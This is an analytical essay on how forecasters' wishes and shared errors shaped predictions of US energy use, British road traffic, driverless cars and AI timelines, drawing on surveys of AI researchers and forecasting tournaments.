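The method used earlier for Japanese exporters and importers can divide the error into a part both sides share and a part due to bias. If the Sierra Club and the Atomic Energy Commission had equal and opposite wishes, their average forecast of 150 quads gives a shared error of 51 quads and a bias of 10 quads on each side. If Lovins and Exxon are the pair, the shared error is 79 quads and the bias about 53. The shared error is larger than the bias for both pairs, which supports the reviewers, but the size of the bias depends heavily on who represents each side. The figures also come from the memory of someone with a stake in the argument.

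Surprise is a weaker excuse for forecasts made after 1973. Both the Department of the Interior's revised figure and Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast came after the embargo. Electric utilities were even slower to adjust. Hogan describes how their reliability council published a new projection every year from 1973 and kept expecting the old growth to return. Plotted together, the projections form a widening fan. Utilities wanted growth, so this could be wishful thinking, but it could equally be assumption drag. Weinberg's institute used much the same information in 1976 to produce a far better range, even though its director wanted more reactors.

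### The soft path

Lovins was 28 and the British representative of Friends of the Earth when he published his article in *Foreign Affairs*. He described two mutually exclusive futures. The "hard path" continued existing policy, with large coal and nuclear plants supplying ever more electricity. On the "soft path", Americans would use energy much more efficiently and gradually switch to small-scale renewable sources, with cleaner uses of coal as a bridge. He argued that the soft path would be cheaper and safer, and could help stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

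The soft path was a normative scenario. Lovins wrote that his graph "works backward from a strategic goal", and that the proportions in it were only illustrative. The graph showed total energy use of about 95 quads in 2000, then a gradual decline. Most official projections were between 130 and 170. Craig and colleagues call his estimate remarkably accurate, and no other forecast they reviewed came as close.

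However, one accurate figure is limited evidence of foresight. According to Weinberg, Lovins expected Americans to use about 90 quads in 1985, while most forecasters expected about 115. They used 76, so Lovins's forecast was 18 per cent too high. His curve was falling by the end of the century, whereas actual energy use rose by 17 per cent during the 1990s, so the two lines were close in 2000 partly because they were crossing.

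A much cruder method would have forecast energy use in 2000 even more accurately. Weinberg recalls that some analysts in the 1970s estimated energy use in quads from the last two digits of the year, so 78 quads in 1978 and 79 in 1979. Extended to 2000, this rule of thumb gives 100 quads, an error of about 1 per cent, even though it doesn't explain why energy use changes.

### A correct total with the wrong parts

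Lovins was much less successful at forecasting where the energy would come from. The review by Craig and colleagues compares his soft path with actual use, but its percentages cannot be right, because they add up to 75 for the soft path and 114 for actual use. Official data show that nuclear power supplied 8 per cent of American energy in 2000, not the 22 per cent given in the review. The soft-path figures below are approximate because Lovins's article shows the mix only as a graph. Oil and gas are the remainder after subtracting the other sources, and the range for renewables covers the readings of the graph by Craig and colleagues and by Smil.

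| Source of energy in 2000 | Soft path | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | about 50% | 63% |
| Coal | 23% | 23% |
| Nuclear | 0% | 8% |
| Renewables | 26–30% | 6% |

Lovins's soft path overestimated renewable energy by at least a factor of four. It underestimated oil and gas, which he wanted to phase down, and included no nuclear power, which he opposed. These errors nearly cancelled, so the total was close to correct.

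Smil calculates a larger error for renewables because he excludes big hydroelectric dams, which Lovins did not count as a soft technology. He finds that new renewables supplied a tenth of what Lovins had anticipated. The comparison is fair, but Smil treats Lovins's graph as a prediction and does not mention the policies it depended on.

Lovins's later account, *A trip down the soft energy path*, calls the total "foresight, but explicitly not a forecast". He attributes the shortfall in renewables to federal policies that were largely hostile for 32 of the 40 years after 1976, whereas his scenario had assumed aggressive support. He also says he was wrong to think natural gas was scarce.

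It is reasonable to defend Lovins's supply mix on the grounds that the country never took the soft path. But by the same reasoning, his energy total cannot count fully in his favour, because it assumed a determined effort to save energy. Some of that effort did happen, including fuel-economy standards for cars, but Lovins himself complains that the standards then stagnated for decades.

In its final year, 2025, Lovins's scenario showed soft technologies meeting virtually all the country's energy needs. EIA (2026) reports that renewables met about 9 per cent of them that year, and that total use was 96 quads, only slightly less than in 2000.

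Errors in parts of a forecast can be hidden even when the forecaster has no obvious cause to promote. Joskow compared the 1979 projection by Resources for the Future, a research institute, with the energy each sector actually used.

| Sector | Projected quads | Actual quads | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 22.0 | 20.5 | +1.5 |
| Commercial buildings | 21.8 | 17.2 | +4.6 |
| Industry | 47.4 | 32.6 | +14.8 |
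| Transport | 15.6 | 26.7 | −11.1 |
| Other | 7.0 | 2.0 | +5.0 |

The total was about 15 quads too high, but the individual errors add up to 37 quads if overestimates and underestimates are not allowed to cancel out. Manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy, although the institute had expected it to grow, and Americans drove far more than it had assumed. Part of the transport error comes from accounting, because the study's figure for 1976 was already about 3 quads below the official one.

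Joskow concludes that this study and the Ford Foundation's have stood the test of time very well, but his own figures could justify a harsher verdict. Both studies forecast that energy use would grow by 40 to 45 quads from 1976. It grew by 25, so their growth forecasts were 60 to 80 per cent too high. Joskow may have been generous because he wrote the paper for a collection honouring the two studies' leaders.

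### Contaminated is not the same as inaccurate

A forecast is contaminated if the forecaster's wishes influenced the choice of number. It can still be accurate if the wish happens to cancel the error that most forecasters share. But if the shared error later changes direction, the same wish will make the forecaster's next error larger.

It isn't clear that this happened to Lovins. His total drew on many engineering studies of potential energy savings, and his values may have affected it mainly by leading him to read those studies. Caring about waste is a legitimate reason to look for it. His mix of energy sources looks more like contamination, since its share for renewables was too high and its share for nuclear power too low. The Atomic Energy Commission made the opposite error about nuclear power, which is the third mark of contamination. But Lovins had labelled his mix as a goal, so much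 of the fault lies with anyone who quoted it as a forecast.

Experts at the time judged these studies partly by whether they liked the conclusions. Martin Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 prominent energy specialists to grade studies from A to E, and divided them into two camps based on their answers to other questions. According to Craig and colleagues, the camp that favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, while the camp that favoured conservation and renewables gave it an A minus. The first camp was kinder to the government's Project Independence report on ending dependence on imported oil, giving it a C, while the second gave it an E. Both camps gave an A to the Ford Foundation's 1979 study, whose forecast of total energy demand was 21 per cent too high.

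The reviewers also had affiliations. Craig gave his address as the Sierra Club's global warming and energy programme. Gadgil and Koomey worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had helped to develop the end-use analysis that their review treats favourably. These affiliations are reasons to check their work, and most of it holds up. The forecasts they criticise were far too high compared with the official figures, and they point out that Lovins's curve was falling while energy use rose. Their two misprints do not help their side, because one makes nuclear power look more successful than it was and the other makes Lovins's mix look worse. Their claim about the Atomic Energy Commission's motive needs more caution, because no one can confirm it from energy statistics.

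RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, now extends his side of the argument to data centres. RMI's *The Road Not Yet Taken* objects that forecasters treat electricity demand as fixed.

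## Assuming that others will come to share one's tastes: forecasts of car use

Anyone who forecasts how much people will drive has to guess what those people will want, such as a bigger garden or a shorter walk to the shops. Forecasters know their own tastes best, and they can easily assume that other people will come to share those tastes.

### A future derived from values

In *Looking Forward* (1969), Kenneth Keyes, who wrote self-help books, and Jacque Fresco, an industrial designer in Miami, openly started their forecast from values. To describe life in the twenty-first century, they proposed to work out what people would value, how they would think and what technology they would have. They looked for ideals that had been gaining support for centuries and chose "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness".

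So many people share that ideal that it rules out very little, and Fresco and Keyes filled in the details from their own views. About thirty years earlier, islanders on Bora-Bora had given Fresco a canoe and then taken it back because he never used it. He came to see this as a system of values based on need instead of ownership. In the future he and Keyes described, people have no money and need no personal possessions. They also need no law against murder, because nobody grows up in conditions that would lead them to kill.

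Keyes and Fresco wrote that people find whatever values they acquire natural, but they did not treat this as a warning about their own forecast. Most people who read the manuscript thought the changes it described might take a thousand years. The two men suspected that they had been too cautious, and suggested that a forecast that seems utterly fantastic may be on the right track. By that standard, readers' disbelief counts in the forecast's favour, so it is hard to see what could have changed the two men's minds.

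Most of their predictions concern the 2060s, so it is too early to grade them. Other futurists gave nearer dates, but their scores depend heavily on the grading rules. Peter Diamandis, a business partner of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, credits him with 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86 per cent, including 12 that were a year or two out. Graded strictly, only 4 of the 59 predictions on the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited had come true by 2022, or 7 per cent. Under strict grading, a prediction fails if any part of it is false, and a statement that something "may" happen does not count because it cannot be wrong. For example, Kurzweil gets no credit for expecting people in 2009 to use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, even though book-sized computers existed.

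The lower score has limits too. A technology that arrives two years late scores zero, the same as one that never arrives, and the list is other people's summary of what Kurzweil wrote. The score also gives bold and safe predictions equal weight, and one of his successes was predicting that the world economy would not collapse. It also can't show that hope caused his errors, because pessimists made similar ones. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s".

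National traffic forecasts are easier to grade, because they give a number and a year, and officials count the traffic.

### British traffic forecasts

For decades British officials forecast how much traffic would grow and planned roads to carry it, an approach critics call "predict and provide". Forecasts for individual roads have shown little overall bias, but the national forecasts have sometimes been far too high and sometimes far too low.

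Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, gives the official forecast published in 1989. Vehicle miles would rise by between 83 and 142 per cent from 1988 to 2025. The minister described the figures as "demand forecasts, not targets" and said the high and low ones were equally possible. The official count, *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025*, puts the actual total at 342.6 billion vehicle miles. The total for 1988 was about 233 billion, so traffic grew by

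342.6 / 233 − 1 = 0.47, or 47 per cent.

The low forecast implied about 426 billion miles, 24 per cent too high, and the high forecast implied 564 billion, 65 per cent too high. The pandemic explains little of the overestimate, since traffic in 2025 was 1.2 per cent above its 2019 level.

The table adds three comparisons. The forecast in the first row is the product of the annual growth rates for five years in Hansard (1989). Hansard (1994) gives a later version of the 1989 forecast, and Jay's *National Transport Model 2008 Forecasts* gives the transport department's central forecast for England. The actual growth in the last row is for Great Britain, where most traffic is in England.

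| Forecast | Period | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual forecasts | 1984 to 1988 | 9–16% | 27% |
| Published in 1989 | 1988 to 2025 | 83–142% | about 47% |
| Given to Parliament in 1994 | 1994 to 2025 | 58–94% | about 31% |
| Published in 2008 | 2003 to 2025 | 32% | about 12% |

Officials seem more likely to have missed the boom of the 1980s and then expected too much of it to continue than to have forecast heavy traffic because they wanted to build roads. Danish road planners had made the opposite mistake when they treated the oil crises as permanent. A wish to build roads could explain the last three rows, but not the first. The department presumably wanted roads just as much in the mid-1980s, yet traffic grew faster than even its high forecast in every year except 1985. In July 1989 a committee of MPs attacked its forecasting record, as Commercial Motor's *The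 volume of traffic on British roads may grow* (1989) reports, at about the time the much higher forecast appeared.

The department's later behaviour is harder to excuse. Carbon Brief's *Government plans to increase road traffic by 40 per cent* quotes a draft planning document in which officials said their model had "performed well in the past at forecasting traffic levels". The article contrasts this claim with a graph from the Campaign for Better Transport, which compared a series of official forecasts with actual traffic and argued that the forecasts were too high. The campaigners want less driving, but anyone can check their comparison against the official figures. The department's confidence resembles resistance to contrary evidence, the fourth mark of contamination, although assumption drag would look the same.

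### Had young people lost interest in cars?

Researchers who thought that driving had peaked made the opposite forecast. Phil Goodwin, a professor of transport policy at the University of the West of England, was the best known of them in Britain. In *Peak Car*, Goodwin (2010) pointed out that rail travel had declined after 1918 and bus travel after 1950, and argued that the evidence suggested car travel had also peaked rather than levelled off.

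He had reasons to think so. British traffic had been flat since 2002, and car drivers in England were covering 7 per cent less distance than in 1997, according to a newspaper column quoted in Urban Demographics' *Chart of day* (2014). Goodwin writes in *Beyond Predict and Provide* that each generation of young people was a little less inclined to drive than the one before and did not catch up as it grew older.

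Goodwin also had a policy in mind. He wrote that the evidence for peak car was not conclusive but that the uncertainty mattered for policy, and his article included the advice that Britain probably should not spend billions on new roads until it was certain of needing them. Three years later the department rejected the theory and forecast 43 per cent more traffic in England by 2040. In *The DfT rejects theory of 'peak car'* (ORourke, 2013), Goodwin responds that if the department was right, congestion would get worse even with all the extra road capacity under discussion. His doubts about relying on new roads therefore did not depend on traffic having peaked, which gave him less reason to exaggerate the evidence for peak car.

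Traffic has since grown to about 13 per cent above its 2002 level, so total traffic had not peaked. But the population has grown too, and the distance British cars covered per person fell by around 8 per cent, from about 4,200 miles in 2002 to about 3,900 in 2025. Working from home since the pandemic probably explains some of that fall. In *Peak Travel, Peak Car and the Future of Mobility*, Goodwin (2012) applied the claim of a peak mainly to car use per head, and only sometimes to total traffic. Judged on car use per head, his claim has been more accurate than the department's forecasts.

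Young people may go without cars because they can't afford them, rather than because their tastes have changed. The economists Christopher Knittel and Elizabeth Murphy tested whether tastes had changed in the United States, where newspapers often claimed that millennials, born from about 1980 to the mid-1990s, did not care about cars. Their study, described in MIT Sloan's *Millennials’ driving preferences are not as different as people believe* (2019), used national travel surveys and census data to compare millennials with members of earlier generations who had similar incomes, families and other circumstances. They found little difference in car ownership, and millennials drove more miles than comparable baby boomers.

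This method could hide a real change in taste. If millennials marry later or live in cities because they want a different kind of life, comparing them only with similar people leaves out part of that change. Knittel and Murphy therefore estimated the effect of those choices separately, and found that together they reduced the number of cars per household by less than 1 per cent. The announcement called the result "bad news for the environment", so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain it.

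The study is compatible with Goodwin's British figures, since the two countries may differ and he was mainly describing how much people drove, not why. But the reason matters for a forecast. If young people drive less because they are poor, they will drive more when their incomes recover, whereas a change in taste might last. American driving fell after 2007 but had passed its old peak by 2015, which fits the income explanation.

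The British department eventually allowed for both possibilities. TransportXtra's *Now we're talking* explains that one of the department's 2015 scenarios assumed people would make fewer and fewer trips until 2040. Officials admitted that they did not know why trips had declined, and that the recession might be partly responsible. By 2022 they were projecting traffic growth of 8 to 54 per cent between 2025 and 2060 in England and Wales, with 22 per cent in the core scenario, according to the RAC Foundation's *Traffic expected to grow under all scenarios, DfT* (2023).

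The Department for Transport (2022) now uses "projections" in the official title of these figures, although it also calls them "forecasts" when describing them. Goodwin (2018), in *How should we use the road traffic forecasts in practice?*, notes that they are meant to describe the future before new policies have had any effect, which makes "projections" the better word.

The core scenario implies traffic growth of about 0.6 per cent a year. The 1989 forecast implied 1.6 to 2.4 per cent, and traffic grew by about 1 per cent a year from 1988 to 2025. Officials who once expected a boom to continue may now be giving too much weight to two decades of slow growth.

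Another dispute is whether models should treat traffic as independent of road building. In 1990 the minister told Parliament that better roads would not measurably affect the overall level of traffic. If so, forecasters can estimate demand first and planners can then decide how much road to build. But according to Goodwin's slides, when cities took road space away from cars, traffic in the affected areas fell by 21.9 per cent on average. The median fall was only 10.6 per cent, because a few schemes with very large effects raised the average, and some drivers may have gone where nobody was counting. Still, if removing road space reduces traffic, adding it probably increases traffic, and a forecast used to justify new roads can then help cause the growth it predicts.

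### Two futures for driverless cars

The effects of driverless cars also depend on taste, because nobody knows how willing people will be to share them. *All I Want for Christmas Is a Driverless Car* (Polzin, 2015) describes the future that many planners expected. If people could summon a car whenever they wanted one, fewer would own one, and cities could replace parking spaces with greenery or denser building. Polzin, a transport researcher, thought that economic theory and the history of the suburbs suggested people would move farther out instead, since someone who can work or sleep in the car can live beside a forest or golf course that used to be too far from the office. He warned of a "very human tendency to bias those visions to match our preferred outcomes".

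Even the names of the two futures reflect a preference. In *When Autonomous Cars Take to the Road*, Guerra (2015) calls people who expect shared cars and less parking optimists, and people who expect more driving and sprawl pessimists. Those labels suit a magazine for planners, but a family that wants a house in the country would swap them. Guerra himself expected driverless cars to make dense areas denser and sprawling areas sprawl further.

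A simple formula shows how much depends on sharing:

vehicle miles = miles travelled by passengers / average number of people per vehicle

Polzin gives the American average as 1.67 people per vehicle, and says that raising it to 2 would cut vehicle miles by about 20 per cent. The formula gives a slightly smaller cut:

1 − 1.67 / 2 = 0.165, or 16.5 per cent.

That saving would disappear if easier travel led people to go 20 per cent further. It would also disappear if driverless cars ran empty for one mile in every six, on the way to their next passenger or a free parking space. A forecaster can therefore predict either more traffic or less by modestly changing an assumption that nobody has yet been able to check.

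Surveys offer some support to both sides. Lang, Rüßmann and colleagues questioned more than 5,500 people in 27 cities in 2015 for *Self-Driving Vehicles, Robo-Taxis, and the Urban Mobility Revolution*, a report by the consultancy BCG and the World Economic Forum. They found that 58 per cent would ride in a driverless car, but only 37 per cent thought they were likely to share a driverless taxi with strangers. Price made a large difference. Given a choice between riding alone in an ordinary taxi for $20 and sharing a driverless one, 11 per cent preferred to share at $20, 37 per cent at $10 and 52 per cent at $5. But respondents also gave reasons for paying extra for a driverless car of their own, including being able to live further from the city. As in the housing surveys, they were describing choices they had never had to make.

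Forecasters did not always predict what they wanted. Peter Calthorpe, a planner who has promoted walkable centres linked by public transport since the 1980s, expected private driverless cars to cause more sprawl and to fill city centres with vehicles carrying one person or nobody. This summary of his views comes from an opponent, Randal O'Toole, who defends suburbs and argues in New Geography that Calthorpe accepts driverless vehicles only when they fit his vision, as driverless buses do. Even in that summary, Calthorpe predicted an outcome he disliked. O'Toole agreed that driverless cars might help people to live further out, but thought they might also revive dense centres, and said he would be happy either way.

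He was less even-handed about timing. In an article for the Cato Institute, he argued that nobody could predict how driverless cars would affect cities, and listed questions about commuting, parking and car-sharing that experts at a recent conference had been unable to answer. Yet he also forecast that the cars would be on sale within ten years and would probably be a dominant form of travel within twenty, and he used that forecast to argue that new rail lines were a waste of money.

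O'Toole reports that the experts' closest agreement was that driverless cars would increase the miles people drive. Many planners want less driving, so they had no obvious reason to wish for that answer, though O'Toole had a reason to repeat it.

### Dated predictions

Todd Litman, who runs a transport research institute in Canada, expected driverless cars to spread slowly. In *Planners are Futurists With a Practical Bent* (2013), he reasoned that cars cost about fifty times as much as phones and computers and last ten times as long, so people would not scrap them just to get a new feature. He allowed two decades for companies to perfect driverless cars and make them affordable, and two more for them to make up a large share of the cars on the road. This forecast suited his preferences, since he worried that enthusiasm for the technology would distract cities from improving buses, pavements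 and cycle routes.

Companies and campaigning think tanks made much bolder forecasts. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX forecast that by 2030 driverless electric cars owned by fleets would provide 95 per cent of the miles Americans travel by car. The planning professor Reid Ewing, who co-wrote *Growing Cooler*, bet his son-in-law $100 that fewer than 40 per cent of cars on the road would drive themselves in 2027 (Ewing 2018, in *Planning for Cars that Drive Themselves*).

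| Who made the prediction | What they predicted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litman, 2013 | Some benefits for wealthy non-drivers in the 2020s or 2030s | Correct |
| Litman, 2013 | Most other benefits in the 2040s to 2060s | Not yet due |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Private car ownership nearly over in big American cities by 2025 | Wrong |
| Almost 90% of the policymakers | A shared driverless fleet operating in some city by 2025 | Correct |
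| 60% of the policymakers | Some city bans traditional car ownership by 2025 | Wrong |
| RethinkX, 2017 | Driverless fleets provide 95% of American car travel by 2030 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Ewing's son-in-law | At least 40% of cars driverless in 2027 | Almost certainly wrong |

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, and that its cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June. But Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total since it started is less than 0.01 per cent of one year's driving. Even if Waymo had driven all those miles in the past year, driverless fleets would have to grow more than ten-thousand-fold by 2030 for RethinkX's forecast to be right. Other companies run driverless taxis too, but far too few to change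 this conclusion.

RethinkX could reply that its forecast period began when regulators approved driverless cars, which it had expected in about 2021. That would make its figure partly a projection, but people quoted it as a forecast, and approval alone has not produced growth on this scale. Zimmer cannot make the same defence. About nine in ten American households still own a car, and so do most households in San Francisco, where driverless taxis are common. Lyft would have profited if people had given up their cars, so Zimmer may have been promoting the company, or he may have believed his forecast. Nobody outside Lyft can tell without an internal forecast to compare with his public one.

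The same policymakers judged the technology better than public taste. Most correctly expected companies to have driverless taxis running by 2025, but most also wrongly expected some city to ban traditional car ownership, which would have required voters to accept a change that many planners wanted and few drivers did.

### An error that planners share

Ewing looks almost certain to win his bet, but he criticised his own profession in the same article. He wrote that planners like him "have tended to underestimate the impact of technology on urban development patterns". His examples were the sprawl that followed cars and motorways, and the rapid rise of Uber and Lyft.

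If he is right, planners share this error, and comparing one planner's forecast with another's would never reveal it. Ewing offers a few examples chosen with hindsight, not a count of forecasts, so his remark is weak evidence of how large the error is. O'Toole, on the other side of the argument over suburbs, gives it some support by quoting a planner who admitted that transport models did not yet include the internet or mobile phones, let alone driverless cars. Ewing also reports a review by Guerra of 25 large regional planning agencies, only one of which had mentioned driverless cars in its long-range plan. An agency might leave them out because it thinks their effects are unknowable, but its plan still assumes in practice that they will have no effect.

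Underestimating what a technology will eventually do is a different mistake from underestimating how soon it will arrive. Planners such as Litman and Ewing correctly expected driverless cars to spread slowly, and raising their forecasts to correct for the profession's past errors would have made those forecasts less accurate. The profession could still be wrong about what happens once driverless cars are common.

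Nobody can yet say whether driverless cars will make cities denser or lead households to give up their own vehicles. Neither question can be answered from today's services, because companies own the cars and run them as taxis, mostly in cities. Waymo's passengers use a shared fleet because that is what the company offers, so their behavior is little guide to what they would do if they could buy a driverless car and keep it at home. Long suburban commutes in driverless cars are even less tested. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several cars drove into a closed construction area, and the company then stopped driverless freeway trips throughout the country.

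## Who makes AI timeline forecasts, and which way they have erred

Forecasts of when AI will match humans at most kinds of work come from a wider range of people than forecasts about driverless cars. Many of these forecasters have money, a career or a cause at stake.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can grade such predictions, compares three made in 2026. Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI's dangers, gave 2028 for AI that can replace the programmers at an AI company. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of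 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of specialists at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Kokotajlo and the panel could both be right, because they forecast different events.

### Five groups and their possible motives

People who distrust an AI forecast can usually think of a reason the forecaster would want to give that answer. The table lists plausible motives for erring in each direction.

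| Group | Reason to give an early date | Reason to give a late date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Makes their work look important | Avoids another round of broken promises |
| Company leaders | Attracts investors and staff | Reassures regulators and the public |
| Safety advocates | Wins attention and donations | They dread early arrival and hope for more time |
| Sceptics | Adds urgency if they want regulation | Their reputation rests on doubting the companies |
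| Generalist forecasters | A bold forecast that comes true stands out | A bold forecast that fails hurts their score |

A critic can find a motive for any wrong forecast after the event, whichever way it erred. The critic can blame a safety advocate's forecast on a desire for publicity if the date proves too early, or on wishful thinking if it proves too late. Some people also belong to two groups. Dario Amodei, for example, runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and has long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.

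The financial motive is clearest among company leaders. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), itself a scenario of rapid progress, notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

Generalist forecasters seem to have the least at stake. They include superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Tournaments reward these forecasters for accuracy, whatever the outcome. Their habits may still mislead them. Someone who has scored well for years by predicting that dramatic changes won't happen will probably predict the same about AI, even if they don't want it to progress slowly.

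### Do optimists become AI researchers?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how experts as a group could give dates that are too early even if no individual's wishes affect their forecast. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to enter the field, and those who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to specialise in it. Researchers will then give earlier dates than equally well-informed people who chose other careers.

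Suppose that of 300 students, 100 expect human-level AI in 20 years, 100 in 40 years and 100 in 60 years. Half of the first group, a quarter of the second and a tenth of the third become AI researchers. These 85 researchers expect it in about 31 years on average, compared with 40 for all 300 students, although nobody has changed their mind.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, looked for this pattern in a collection of published predictions. People working specifically on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn gave earlier dates than outsiders. Some of the samples were tiny, with only six statements since 2000 from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts concluded that experts' dates were probably too early by decades, but acknowledged that the gap could also exist because people closest to the work know more.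 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the concern about selection but cites AI Impacts for it, so it isn't independent evidence.

Optimism here means expecting fast progress, not a good result. People who think AGI is near and dangerous have a strong reason to go into AI safety, so because of the same selection effect, safety advocates could also tend to forecast early dates.

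### Forecasting AI within one's own lifetime

Some also suspect that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this idea to Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, who proposed that most favourable predictions about technology fall at the latest date the predictor could live to see. Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, had reportedly collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into a computer, and found that each predictor's date matched the year they would turn 70. Kelly heard this second-hand, and nobody kept the data.

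Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive close to their own expected death. They collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and 12 of those dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each expected death, about 17 per cent would have fallen that close, so the dates show little sign of clustering.

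If people expected AI at the end of their own lives, a 70-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. In the version of the data that AI Impacts used, age accounted for only about 0.03 per cent of the variation in predicted wait (a correlation of −0.017).

Both tests are evidence against the influence of one particular wish, the hope that AI will let people live for ever. But people with that hope might still give earlier dates than other people, without choosing dates near the end of their own lives. AI Impacts also points out that the hope should affect predictions of mind-copying, which might prevent death directly, more than predictions of human-level AI. A looser version of the law, that people expect AI within their lifetimes, is of little use as a test, because almost any young person who expects AI in 20 years will fit it.

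Armstrong and Sotala found weak support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. A cynical explanation is that experts choose a date near enough to make their work sound relevant, but far enough away that they can retire before anyone checks. But 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts, such as journalists, fell in the same range. Most non-experts had no research to promote, so perhaps people just say twenty years when they don't know.

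Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which studied the dangers of advanced AI. They had some reason to welcome a result that cleared people like themselves of wishful thinking. However, they published the data and invited readers to make their own estimates. They also reported an unflattering result, finding no sign that experts predicted any better than non-experts.

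### What AI researchers expect and want

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey in 2022 had put the date at 2060.

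The answers depended heavily on the wording. The date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question covered every occupation instead of every task, even though occupations consist of tasks. People also expected such machines sooner when asked in which year the chance would reach 50 per cent (17 years away) than when asked for the chance by a given year (34 years away). Differences this large would make it hard to detect a preference that moved forecasts by a few years.

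A shared desire for fast progress cannot easily explain the average forecast, because the researchers disagreed about how fast progress should be. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. If each person's forecast leaned towards their preferred speed, many of those biases would cancel out. Attitudes may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The surveys' questions differ, so comparing the results does not show how far opinion has moved.

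Optimism about the effects of AI did not always go with early dates either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely well for humanity and a 2 per cent chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Yet in the combined forecast, human-level AI did not have an even chance of arriving until 2060. The team also recontacted 49 people who had answered a similar survey in 2016, and their combined date for an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that change could be due to chance.

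Only 7.6 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and 10.3 per cent about its effects on society. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that the survey had not mainly attracted people with an ideological interest in AI's future. It also suggests that many of the answers were fairly quick guesses by people whose expertise was in other subjects.

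In the paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents who had thought a lot about the matter gave a median probability of 9 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. More thought may have led people to a better estimate, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. The results are consistent with both explanations.

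The survey's organisers may also have preferences. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the dangers of AI, funded the survey. To avoid attracting mainly worried people, the team described the subject only vaguely in its invitations and offered $50 for taking part. It also compared people who answered with people who did not, and found no differences large enough to affect the results much. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

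### Why well-informed people disagree about the danger

The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with generalists in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters, 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among 15 specialists in threats to human survival. The specialists' estimates may be higher because they know more, but people who fear extinction are also more likely to make a career of studying it. Nobody will be able to test these explanations against the outcome for decades.

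In a follow-up, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their reasons over several weeks. By the end, the worried group's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 per cent and the sceptics' about 0.1 per cent. Disagreements about what would happen in the next few years explained little of the gap. The institute attributed more of it to general outlook, such as how readily people believe that the world can change drastically. That outlook could come from people's values or their reading of history, and the study could not separate the two.

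Experts can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about computers capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 specialists in the subject, 18 experts in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. The median participant gave a 50 per cent chance that such a computer would exist by 2050. The AI experts guessed that their peers' median was 32 per cent, but it was 50. A forecaster who adjusts an estimate to match colleagues' views may therefore move towards a figure those colleagues don't hold.

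Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider the subject important. Caviola also worked on a larger survey with a more representative sample of AI researchers. Those researchers and members of the American public also gave 2050 as the date for an even chance. Selection therefore seems to have had little effect on that answer, though it may have affected others.

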